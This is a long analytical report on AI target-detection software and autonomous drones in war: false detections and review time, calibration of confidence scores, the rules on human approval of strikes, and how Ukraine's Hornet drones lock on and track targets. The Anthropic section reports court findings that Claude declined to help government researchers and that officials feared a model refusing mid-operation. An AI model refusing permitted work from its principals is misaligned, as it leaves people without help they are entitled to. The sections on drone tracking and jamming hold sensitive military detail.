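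Reviewing the 268 cues takes 1.5 hours at 20 seconds each. Allowing three minutes each, enough to open a second image or check a map of friendly positions, raises the total to 13.4 hours. Maven reportedly produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre. At that rate, an area ten kilometres by ten kilometres would produce 1,000 wrong detections, which would take 50 hours to review at three minutes each.

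In the Missouri group's earlier study, analysts reviewed the 2,100 candidates in about 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each. Searching the whole area by eye had taken an average of 60 hours, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wanted AI That Can Spy*. A glance may well be enough to tell a ring of launch pads from a car park, but it would not be enough to tell a working howitzer from a dummy. Cannaday and colleagues also warn of "error fatigue", in which long lists of wrong detections tire analysts and lower their opinion of the software.

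### Moving the threshold

A force can shorten the list by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more vehicles. The middle row below repeats the tile example, and the other two use invented rates.

| Threshold | True cues | False cues | Share right | Vehicles missed | Review at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 5 hours |
| Middle | 70 | 198 | 26% | 30 | 13.4 hours |
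| Low | 85 | 594 | 13% | 15 | 34 hours |

A commander choosing between the rows should look at the extra cues that each lower threshold adds. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 20 true cues and 148 false ones, so 12 per cent of the extra cues are true. Lowering it from middle to low adds 15 true cues and 396 false ones, so only 4 per cent are true. If missing a gun is as bad as handling 20 false cues, an extra cue is worth showing when its chance of being true is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. The middle threshold would then be the best of the three. But the harm from a false cue includes the chance that the reviewer approves it and somebody fires at a tractor, which could justify a much higher threshold.

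Raising the detection threshold also has diminishing returns. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, a 2025 mathematical study of screening large populations for a few targets, shows that stricter criteria cut false alarms quickly at first, but the share of flags that are correct can level off once the criteria start to exclude many real targets.

The threshold that works best on a test set may be wrong for the field. Cannaday and colleagues chose their thresholds on tiles where missile sites were far more common than in the area they searched. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-generated images, advises users to set thresholds using their own base rate. At a base rate of 1 per cent, one detector in the study had a precision of 0.57, while a combination of several detectors had a precision of 0.13 because it raised false alarms 9.4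 times as often.

### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90 per cent

The 5 per cent rule works only if the operator knows how likely each cue is to be right, and a detector's raw score may be a poor guide to that. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, explain that the last step of an image classifier converts its outputs into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. That step does not ensure that the numbers match how often the classifier is right, even though they look like probabilities.

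They tested a network that sorts photographs into vehicles and animals. Its scores on 10,000 test images were far too close to 0 and 1, so they fitted a curve that converts a raw score x into a calibrated probability p:

p = δx^γ ÷ [δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ]

If δ and γ were both 1, the curve would leave every score unchanged. The best fit had δ at 0.89 and γ at 0.17, which pulls extreme scores strongly towards the middle. On this curve, a raw score of 0.9 for "vehicle" corresponds to a probability of about 56 per cent, and a score of 0.99 to about 66 per cent.

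To check a detector's calibration, testers group its boxes by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its boxes that are right. If boxes scoring around 0.9 are right 60 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.3. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each group. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes two weaknesses of this measure. A missed howitzer has no score, so the average leaves it out. Detectors also produce many boxes with scores near zero, which can dominate the average although no operator would see them.

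Correcting the scores after training often works well on familiar images. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that it sharply reduced the calibration error of every detector on every dataset tested. But a calibrated score depends on how common vehicles were in the images used for calibration. Suppose a force calibrates its software on tiles of which half contain a vehicle, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 tile in 100 contains a vehicle in the field, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 per cent, even if vehicles and empty ground look exactly as they did in the calibration images.

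Small targets cause a different problem, which Zhang and Su (2026) studied using thermal drone images of people in *Correctness Metric Matters*. The usual training method for better calibration lowers the score of any box that overlaps too little with the true one. This method increased the calibration error on small targets, where a shift of a pixel or two can ruin the overlap. Using a distance-based measure instead, which penalizes tiny boxes less, reduced the error without hurting detection. An operator who only needs to know that something is there should therefore ask what the developers counted as a correct detection before relying on a low score.

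### When the conditions change

Confidence scores can be badly wrong when conditions change. Major General Simpson's missile recogniser, for example, was 90 per cent confident but right only 25 per cent of the time. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, carried in the December news round-up of Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), the first data came from a sensor used to look for a single missile at a slant. The new data came from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson considered the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy.

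The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so we cannot tell from this case which change caused the poor performance. Simpson also didn't say how many images the test used, or whether 25 per cent was the share of detections that were correct. If that is what the figure meant, an operator who took the scores at face value would expect ten wrong cues in every 100 and receive 75. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would not help much if most of the wrong cues scored around 0.9.

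More recent research suggests that this failure is common, though usually milder. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) found that a digit recogniser's calibration error rose about tenfold on a different collection of digits. According to the review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), detectors in new conditions can also become underconfident, and the error can vary with the class and size of the object. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), corrections fitted to familiar data still reduced overconfidence in changed conditions, so they are worth having, though they may not fully solve the problem.

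Making a detector's confidence scores more reliable does not recover the vehicles it misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration made the scores more reliable, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear weather. In another test, a detector with thresholds tuned on familiar images failed mainly by missing objects in images from elsewhere. A force that uses the same threshold in summer and winter therefore has no guarantee that the detector will find the same share of vehicles in both.

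To recalibrate properly, developers need human-labelled images from the new conditions. Franck and colleagues propose a chart that signals when recalibration is needed. It compares each prediction with what turned out to be there, keeps a running total of the evidence that the scores no longer fit, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. An army would rarely learn whether the cues its staff rejected were real targets, so the chart would have to rely mostly on those they investigated or struck.

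### When the reviewer and the software make the same mistake

A real reviewer may reject fewer than the 90 per cent of false cues assumed in the tile example. The false cues are the 198 empty tiles that the software rated most like vehicles, and some will look like vehicles to a person too. Someone who could dismiss 99 per cent of ordinary fields might do much worse on these.

Suppose 98 of the false cues are shadows and odd textures that fool only the software, and the other 100 are dummies and wrecks that fool people as well. A reviewer who sees only the flagged image passes 63 real vehicles, 5 shadows or textures, and 90 dummies and wrecks, so only 40 per cent of the objects passed are real. Suppose the reviewer also sees a thermal image, which exposes 80 per cent of those 90 dummies and wrecks but leads the reviewer to reject 10 per cent of the 63 real vehicles because they are cold.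 The reviewer then passes 57 real vehicles and 23 false cues, so 71 per cent are real. A larger copy of the original image could help with the shadows but not much with the dummies.

The same reasoning applies to software that combines sensors. If each of three detectors finds 70 per cent of vehicles, flags 2 per cent of empty tiles and errs independently of the others, at least two will agree on about 78 of the 100 vehicles and 12 of the 9,900 empty tiles, so about 87 per cent of the cues would be right. If all three always make the same errors, the figure stays at 26 per cent.

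Wang and colleagues describe the results from their three cameras as "largely independent". Some of their examples support this. Their near-infrared detector mistook woodland for a plastic tank, for instance, and a thermal camera is unlikely to lead to the same mistake because it doesn't respond to the colour of leaves. But they do not report how often two of their detectors made the same mistake in the same place. Without that number, neither a program nor a reviewer can estimate how much agreement between two sensors raises the probability that a flagged object is a real target.

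## Which rules require a human to approve a strike?

Officials often say that a person approves every strike. That claim may rest on a treaty, a government policy, a clause in a supplier's contract or only a press statement. These bind different people, and some are much easier to drop than others.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that have joined it, and through them their forces | The member states together, though any of them can withdraw |
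| National policy | The country's own defence ministry and forces | The ministry or the government |
| Contract term | The supplier and the buyer | The two parties, by agreement |
| Public statement | Usually nobody | Whoever made it |

### What the law of armed conflict demands

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the most detailed treaty rules on choosing targets. Russia, Ukraine, the UK and China have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but many of its rules are also part of customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

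Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. An enemy howitzer nearly always meets this definition, but a farmer's tractor under a tarpaulin does not.

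How much checking is feasible depends on the situation. When the UK ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. If the gun under the net isn't firing and a drone with a thermal camera is nearby, staff can probably spare three minutes for a second look, and the duty would then require one. If the gun is shelling a village, they may have to decide with less checking. But in the earlier example, only 26 per cent of cues marked a vehicle, so staff who fired on the cue alone would have verified almost nothing.

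Article 57 also requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A crew that sees a van pull up beside the howitzer must reconsider. Crews cannot recall a shell after firing it, so the checks before firing matter more with such weapons.

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a force must treat a person as a civilian if it is unsure of their status. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. This presumption covers a barn beside a howitzer, but probably not a gun-shaped object under a military net, to which only the general duty to verify targets applies. Neither article gives a percentage at which doubt ends, so no one can derive a detector's confidence threshold from the treaty. The UK has declared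 that it applies the presumption in Article 50 only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information.

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I lists camouflage and decoys among the lawful ruses of war, so the other side may use them to create doubt about targets. A force that shells a dummy howitzer in an empty field usually hasn't broken the law.

Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This is hard to apply to detectors, which developers may retrain every few weeks, because the article does not specify how much a weapon must change to count as new. It is also debatable whether software that only lists possible targets is a "means or method". States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn how a government has answered either question.

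### Does the law presuppose human judgement?

None of these articles mentions a person approving each strike. Those who think the law still requires human judgement rely on its wording and purpose. Article 57 places duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, and only people can stand trial for neglecting them. Deciding whether civilian harm would be excessive means weighing, for example, harm to a family in a farmhouse against the military value of destroying a gun, and a confidence score measures neither. In its criticism of US policy, Human Rights Watch (2023) calls human judgement essential for complying with the law.

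The usual reply is that people must judge, but can do so before the weapon finds its target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find a target and attack it. A commander authorises the use of force and someone launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it after that. In Horowitz's view, accountable people have still made the decision, as they do with today's radar-guided missiles. One could add that if software identified vehicles more reliably than tired soldiers, the duty to do everything feasible might even require a force to use it.

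The reply is most convincing where there are few things the weapon shouldn't hit. Horowitz himself argues that autonomous weapons are easier to envision in "cleaner" environments, and that an autonomous tank would be among the hardest to build and test. A wood that may contain a howitzer, a tractor, two wrecks and a dummy is not a clean environment, and a commander who authorised a search of it an hour ago could not have known about the van. The disagreement is therefore over how much a person can know in advance about what the weapon will encounter.

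A reviewer who receives no evidence to check can still approve a strike with a last-moment click, without verifying anything.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires developers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies to weapon design, and the directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch criticised the department for keeping this wording from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

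The directive cannot mean that a person must approve each strike, because it sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. Three senior officials must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree again before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision. The Navy's Phalanx gun, for instance, has an automatic mode for when missiles arrive faster than a person can engage them.

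Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, confirms that the drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". He would like officials to stop using it because it suggests closer supervision of each weapon than even many existing weapons receive. He says the US government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer, for the same reason. Horowitz argues for faster adoption of autonomous weapons, but he is well placed to know what the drafters intended.

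Pentagon officials still describe a stricter practice than Directive 3000.09 requires. One official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and added that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. That may accurately describe what the department does now, but it could end the practice without changing the directive.

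Several of its provisions are relevant to hidden vehicles. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and the definition of "failure" lists decoys as a possible cause. The senior officials must review an approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, or the countermeasures it is likely to meet, differ substantially from those in the original approval. A new camouflage pattern could in principle be such a change.

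The directive also limits what counts as an operator selecting a target. A particular formation of tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. If an operator orders a drone to attack any 2S3 in the wood rather than a particular gun, the drone is autonomous and would normally need the senior review.

### Why most target-finding software falls outside it

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems and expressly excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone or, on the ordinary reading, a map display such as Maven's. The directive mentions "cuing potential targets to operators" as one of the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform, so the same detector could be subject to the directive on an armed drone but exempt on an unarmed one.

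This gap affects the quality of review. The directive requires the makers of a weapon to give operators an interface they can readily understand, and to use technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and have explained to them. These requirements would help a reviewer decide whether to trust a detection box drawn over camouflage netting, but the directive does not apply them to the software that produces most cues. CSIS wants regulation to close the gap by treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system.

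Other Pentagon guidance covers AI more broadly but is less binding. In 2021 the department set out six tenets of "responsible AI" in a memo that encourages testing, oversight and monitoring during use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

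Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". Ignoring them therefore does not break a rule in the way that fielding an unreviewed autonomous weapon would.

### The American rules in 2026

On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also calls for a review every year to keep up with AI's capabilities and ensure that the systems respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No new version appears to be public, and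 it is unclear whether the department has issued one.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. The passages of the new targeting manual that Bloomberg saw give Gallego some grounds for concern. They warn that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They also acknowledge "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the manual does not provide.

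Congress has considered turning parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June for the annual defence authorization act. The text repeats the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement and specifies some of what this involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses.

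Investigators could check those records after a strike on a tractor, but the text as Liang describes it does not require a human to approve each strike. It categorically bans delegating only one decision, the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The act still seemed unsettled in December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts in Congress about another part of it, a new command for autonomous warfare.

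### What other governments have committed to

Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that it follows a human-in-the-loop principle. This is only a public statement, so the ministry can choose how far to follow it. Ukraine has also tested drones that find and strike moving ground targets by themselves. Such drones are compatible with the principle if an operator picks the target before the drone attacks, but hard to reconcile with it if the operator only picks an area to search.

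The UK's position is less restrictive. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and said it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. Involvement could mean approving each strike or setting limits on where and for how long a weapon may search. NATO's 2021 principles for AI are looser still. They include appropriate judgement and care and clear human responsibility, which a commander can bear without seeing any particular cue.

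China told the UN talks in 2022 that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them narrowly. Such a weapon must have several features at once, including no human control at any point in its task and no means of stopping it. A drone that hunts howitzers by itself but has an abort button would not meet that definition. Russia has long argued in the same talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons.

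Israel was also among the major military powers that opposed new binding rules in November 2026, along with the United States and Russia, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters' reporting.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

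Before the review conference of November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Ukraine supported or was prepared to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*. Diplomats told reporters that Russian objections over procedure had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

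The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu said the possibility of a binding treaty "is still open", but the instrument could also be non-binding.

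The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and pointed out that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations.

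A drone that hunts vehicles would fall under the Red Cross's restrictions unless it were unpredictable. That exception could cover many such drones, because new terrain sharply reduced accuracy in Shaya's experiments, as unfamiliar camouflage did in the TNO test. Whether a drone counts as unpredictable would depend on whether states judge it by its test results or by how it might perform against an enemy who keeps changing camouflage.

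Software that prompts a strike but leaves the attack to people may fall outside any such treaty, because the experts' mandate covers lethal autonomous weapon systems. A state could then accept a ban on some of these weapons and still let its staff approve a strike on a howitzer every few seconds.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to impose limits through their contracts. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, did so, and the dispute went to court. Armed forces can use such models for the staff work that follows a detection.

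Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's account of how the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence work.

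As worded, Anthropic's prohibition covered weapons that act on their own. It would not have required anyone to approve each strike, or to review a cue carefully, in operations where people made the decisions. During the dispute, the military kept using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to *The Washington Post*, quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

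Anthropic argues that AI models are not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The Pentagon maintains that private companies should not constrain military action. The Justice Department argued in court that Anthropic's restrictions created uncertainty about how the military could use Claude and might disable the military's systems during an operation. It also insisted that the designation was made because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of the company's opinions on AI safety.

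Two courts have reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California called one supply chain designation of Anthropic "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of how the technology works. In March she had said that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude".

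On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on evidence that Anthropic's model had declined to help researchers at a government agency with their questions, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The judges found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and held that this statute does not require hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

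Neither court had to decide whether a person should approve a strike. The cases do show that a supplier's contract is a weak safeguard, since a buyer who dislikes the terms can look for another supplier. The June memorandum weakens this safeguard further. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, and to bar suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval.

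In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because, in three major cases since 2018, it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

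## What exactly does the human approve, and when?

People use "approval" for at least four different acts. One officer might study the howitzer for a day before ordering an attack, while another sends a drone to search the wood for any artillery it can find. Both can truthfully say that a human approved the strike, but the second officer never saw the gun. The times in the last two rows of the table follow from the reported speeds and ranges of the Hornet, the American-made drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply trucks.

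| What the person does | What the person knows | Time before impact | Can anyone still stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a target after study | Images from several sensors, positions of friendly units, an estimate of civilian harm | Minutes to days | Yes, until the crew fires; after that, only if the weapon has a working link |
| Approves one flagged object on a live feed and keeps control of the weapon | The current picture, with a box and a label | Seconds to minutes | Yes, while the link works |
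| Locks a drone onto an object that it then follows alone | The picture at the moment of locking | About 5 to 18 seconds | Only if the link survives and the drone accepts an order to abort |
| Authorises a search for a class of object in an area | The area, the kind of target and older intelligence, but not the object the drone will hit | Up to two and a half hours | Only if someone is watching over a working link |

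A crew can check a target carefully before locking a drone onto it. In a press account held by the AI Incident Database, Russian jammers had stopped earlier attempts to hit a building in the village of Borysivka, so a Ukrainian crew tried with a Bumblebee, a small attack drone with AI guidance. One man compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. The pilot then flipped a switch to give up control of the drone, which lost its link on the way down and continued the attack. Because the building could not move, what the crew knew when they locked on was still true at impact.

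If an attack near Bakhmut about two years ago happened as described, people launched drones to search for targets but did not choose what they hit. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew there without any link to an operator, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Crews who later flew other drones over the area found that the attack had hit a truck and a couple of soldiers. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence that such a weapon has killed soldiers.

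### How a Hornet attack works

The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone with a 2.2-metre wingspan and a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov Corps described how his side uses it. Each unit is responsible for a section of road, and intelligence staff tell it which vehicles and cargoes to prioritise. The unit then sends drones to that section in "hunting mode". According to Forces News, the Hornet navigates across the front by comparing the ground below with stored maps, and sends pictures to its operator only when it is far behind Russian lines.

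*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), an article based largely on Russian examinations of wreckage, reports that the operator sees prompts naming the types of possible targets the software has found and decides which one to attack. The drone locks on from about 300 to 500 metres and dives. RFE/RL calls this a "choose-and-forget" attack. In the table's terms, the operator approves a flagged object and gives up control of the weapon almost at once.

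Shumlianskyi gives a cruising speed of 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and a diving speed of up to 200. The drone would therefore cover the last 300 to 500 metres in 5 to 18 seconds.

The operator may not have much longer to choose. Recognition software on Ukrainian drones works at an average range of one kilometre in combat, according to CSIS. If the Hornet's does too, the drone takes 15 to 25 seconds at cruising speed to get from there to its locking distance. In that time an operator could reject an obvious bus, but would struggle to tell whether a plain lorry is military or civilian. The operator would have longer if the drone circled, or if one drone watched the target while another hit it, as in one Azov video.

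RFE/RL reports that a single operator could oversee several Hornets at once. If two flag vehicles at the same moment, the operator has about half as long to decide on each.

### Can the Hornet choose its own targets?

A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human". Some experts think the Hornet drone can identify and strike targets by itself. Both could be right, because crews may authorize every strike even if the drone is capable of attacking without them.

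The best evidence of the capability comes from the Azov officer, whose unit uses it. The officer said the AI can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator, and that "technically men can be out of this loop". Azov's policy is to leave the decision to the operator, to avoid relying too much on AI. The officer was answering a question about two drones, the Hornet and the Darts, so the remark may not apply fully to both.

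Janes also credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of the drones towards a rough area and have AI direct them onto targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Brown's description leaves open whether an operator approves each target.

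A source close to Perennial Autonomy, the Hornet's maker, said the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement, according to *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). This is evidence against full autonomy in the Hornet, but the source was explaining the Bumblebee's design and did not discuss the Hornet's software.

Most descriptions of actual attacks include an operator. Euromaidan Press (2026) says the operator's role is "just to approve the targets the Hornet designates", and the German newspaper *Bild*, cited by UNITED24 Media, also describes an operator approving targets the software has highlighted. But Brave1's "always" is stronger than other Ukrainian statements. The Azov officer said a person "usually" makes the final decision. A Ukrainian arms makers' association said most combat systems keep a human in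 the loop, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Год до войны без людей?* (2026).

The Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin claims that the Americans have handed the whole choice to program code. According to the subheading of Feshchuk (2026), *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, on a Russian state news site, Hornets use AI to target civilian objects, but in the quotations Kuzyakin only warns that a bus could be hit. He works for one side in the war and cites no specific strike as evidence.

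To test whether the Hornet can select a target itself, inspectors could cut its link on a range before any vehicle comes into view. An attack on a vehicle would show that it can. If it did not attack, inspectors would still need to check whether a software setting had disabled the function.

To check what happens in practice, inspectors would need records from a random sample of real strikes, showing when the software flagged the object, what picture the operator saw, when the operator gave the command and when the drone hit. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, so there are plenty of cases to sample. If 300 randomly chosen strikes all had an operator's command on record, inspectors could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of strikes lacked one.

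Drones that work without a communications link may leave no operator logs or video, according to Small Wars Journal. Inspectors would have to include strikes with missing records, because those are the most likely to have happened without a command.

### Why jamming moves the decision earlier

An operator can choose an object only while the drone is sending back a picture of it. If a jammer on a truck cuts the link at 500 metres, the operator has to choose before the drone gets that close. If jamming covers the last three kilometres, the operator has to choose from farther away than that. If there is no link anywhere in the area, the only decision left is whether to launch.

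Steep dives also sometimes interrupt the Hornet's connection to the Starlink satellites, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider, according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg. If the connection drops, the lock lets the drone continue towards the target a person chose.

Some pilots lock on from much further away than the Hornet's 500 metres. One gave the example of locking on to a car from two to three kilometres away, according to Pavlov and Hunder in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. At the Hornet's cruising speed, that would leave one to two minutes before impact. The target would also appear in less detail. Through the same lens, a truck three kilometres away looks one sixth as wide as at 500 metres and covers one thirty-sixth as many pixels.

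An October 2026 report by Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, is headlined (in translation) "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". A drone could finish an attack without an operator because the link failed after somebody chose the target, or because nobody chose it at all. The report quotes someone delighted that AI can see a target from a kilometre away and put a square on it when a human operator may not see it. An operator who approves such a square is relying on the software's label, even if the link works perfectly.

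The military benefit appears to be large. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. The figures are round, and some of the people CSIS interviewed were manufacturers with products to sell. The study covers the war up to about December 2024, before the Hornet arrived in spring 2025. CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but the midpoints of its ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, differ by a factor of five.

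The estimate measures whether the drone reaches its target, not whether the operator chose the right one. Suppose operators launch 100 drones and choose a real military target 76 times. At a success rate of 15 per cent, the drones hit about 11 real targets and four wrong ones. At 75 per cent, they hit 57 real targets and 18 wrong ones. The ratio of wrong hits to real ones stays the same, but a mistaken approval is five times as likely to end in a hit.

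### What can go wrong after the lock

The drone's computer tracks a target by storing its outline, colour and texture and comparing each new camera frame with that record, according to the Russian site VPK.name, which cites Forces News. The drone steers to keep the matching object in the middle of the frame, but it does not check again whether that object is a lawful target.

The tracker can switch to following the wrong vehicle. For example, if two green trucks pass each other and one briefly hides the other, both may match the stored record. A system described in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* can follow targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. This ability is useful against a fleeing truck, but it does not show that the system can tell that truck from an identical one.

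A civilian vehicle can also drive up while the tracker is working properly. Two vehicles approaching each other, each driving at 60 kilometres an hour, close more than 300 metres in ten seconds. A bus that was well outside the picture when the operator locked onto a truck could therefore be beside the truck at impact. The operator might be able to abort if the link is working, but without a link the drone would continue because the truck still matches.

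If the truck disappears under trees, the drone may lose it and then find the wrong vehicle. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that such a drone heads for the object that most closely resembles an image or short video in its memory. The closest match might be another army truck or a civilian truck of the same make. The US targeting manual requires staff to fix a target again after losing track of it. A drone that fixes the target again by itself has in effect chosen a new one, although the log would still contain the operator's approval of the old one.

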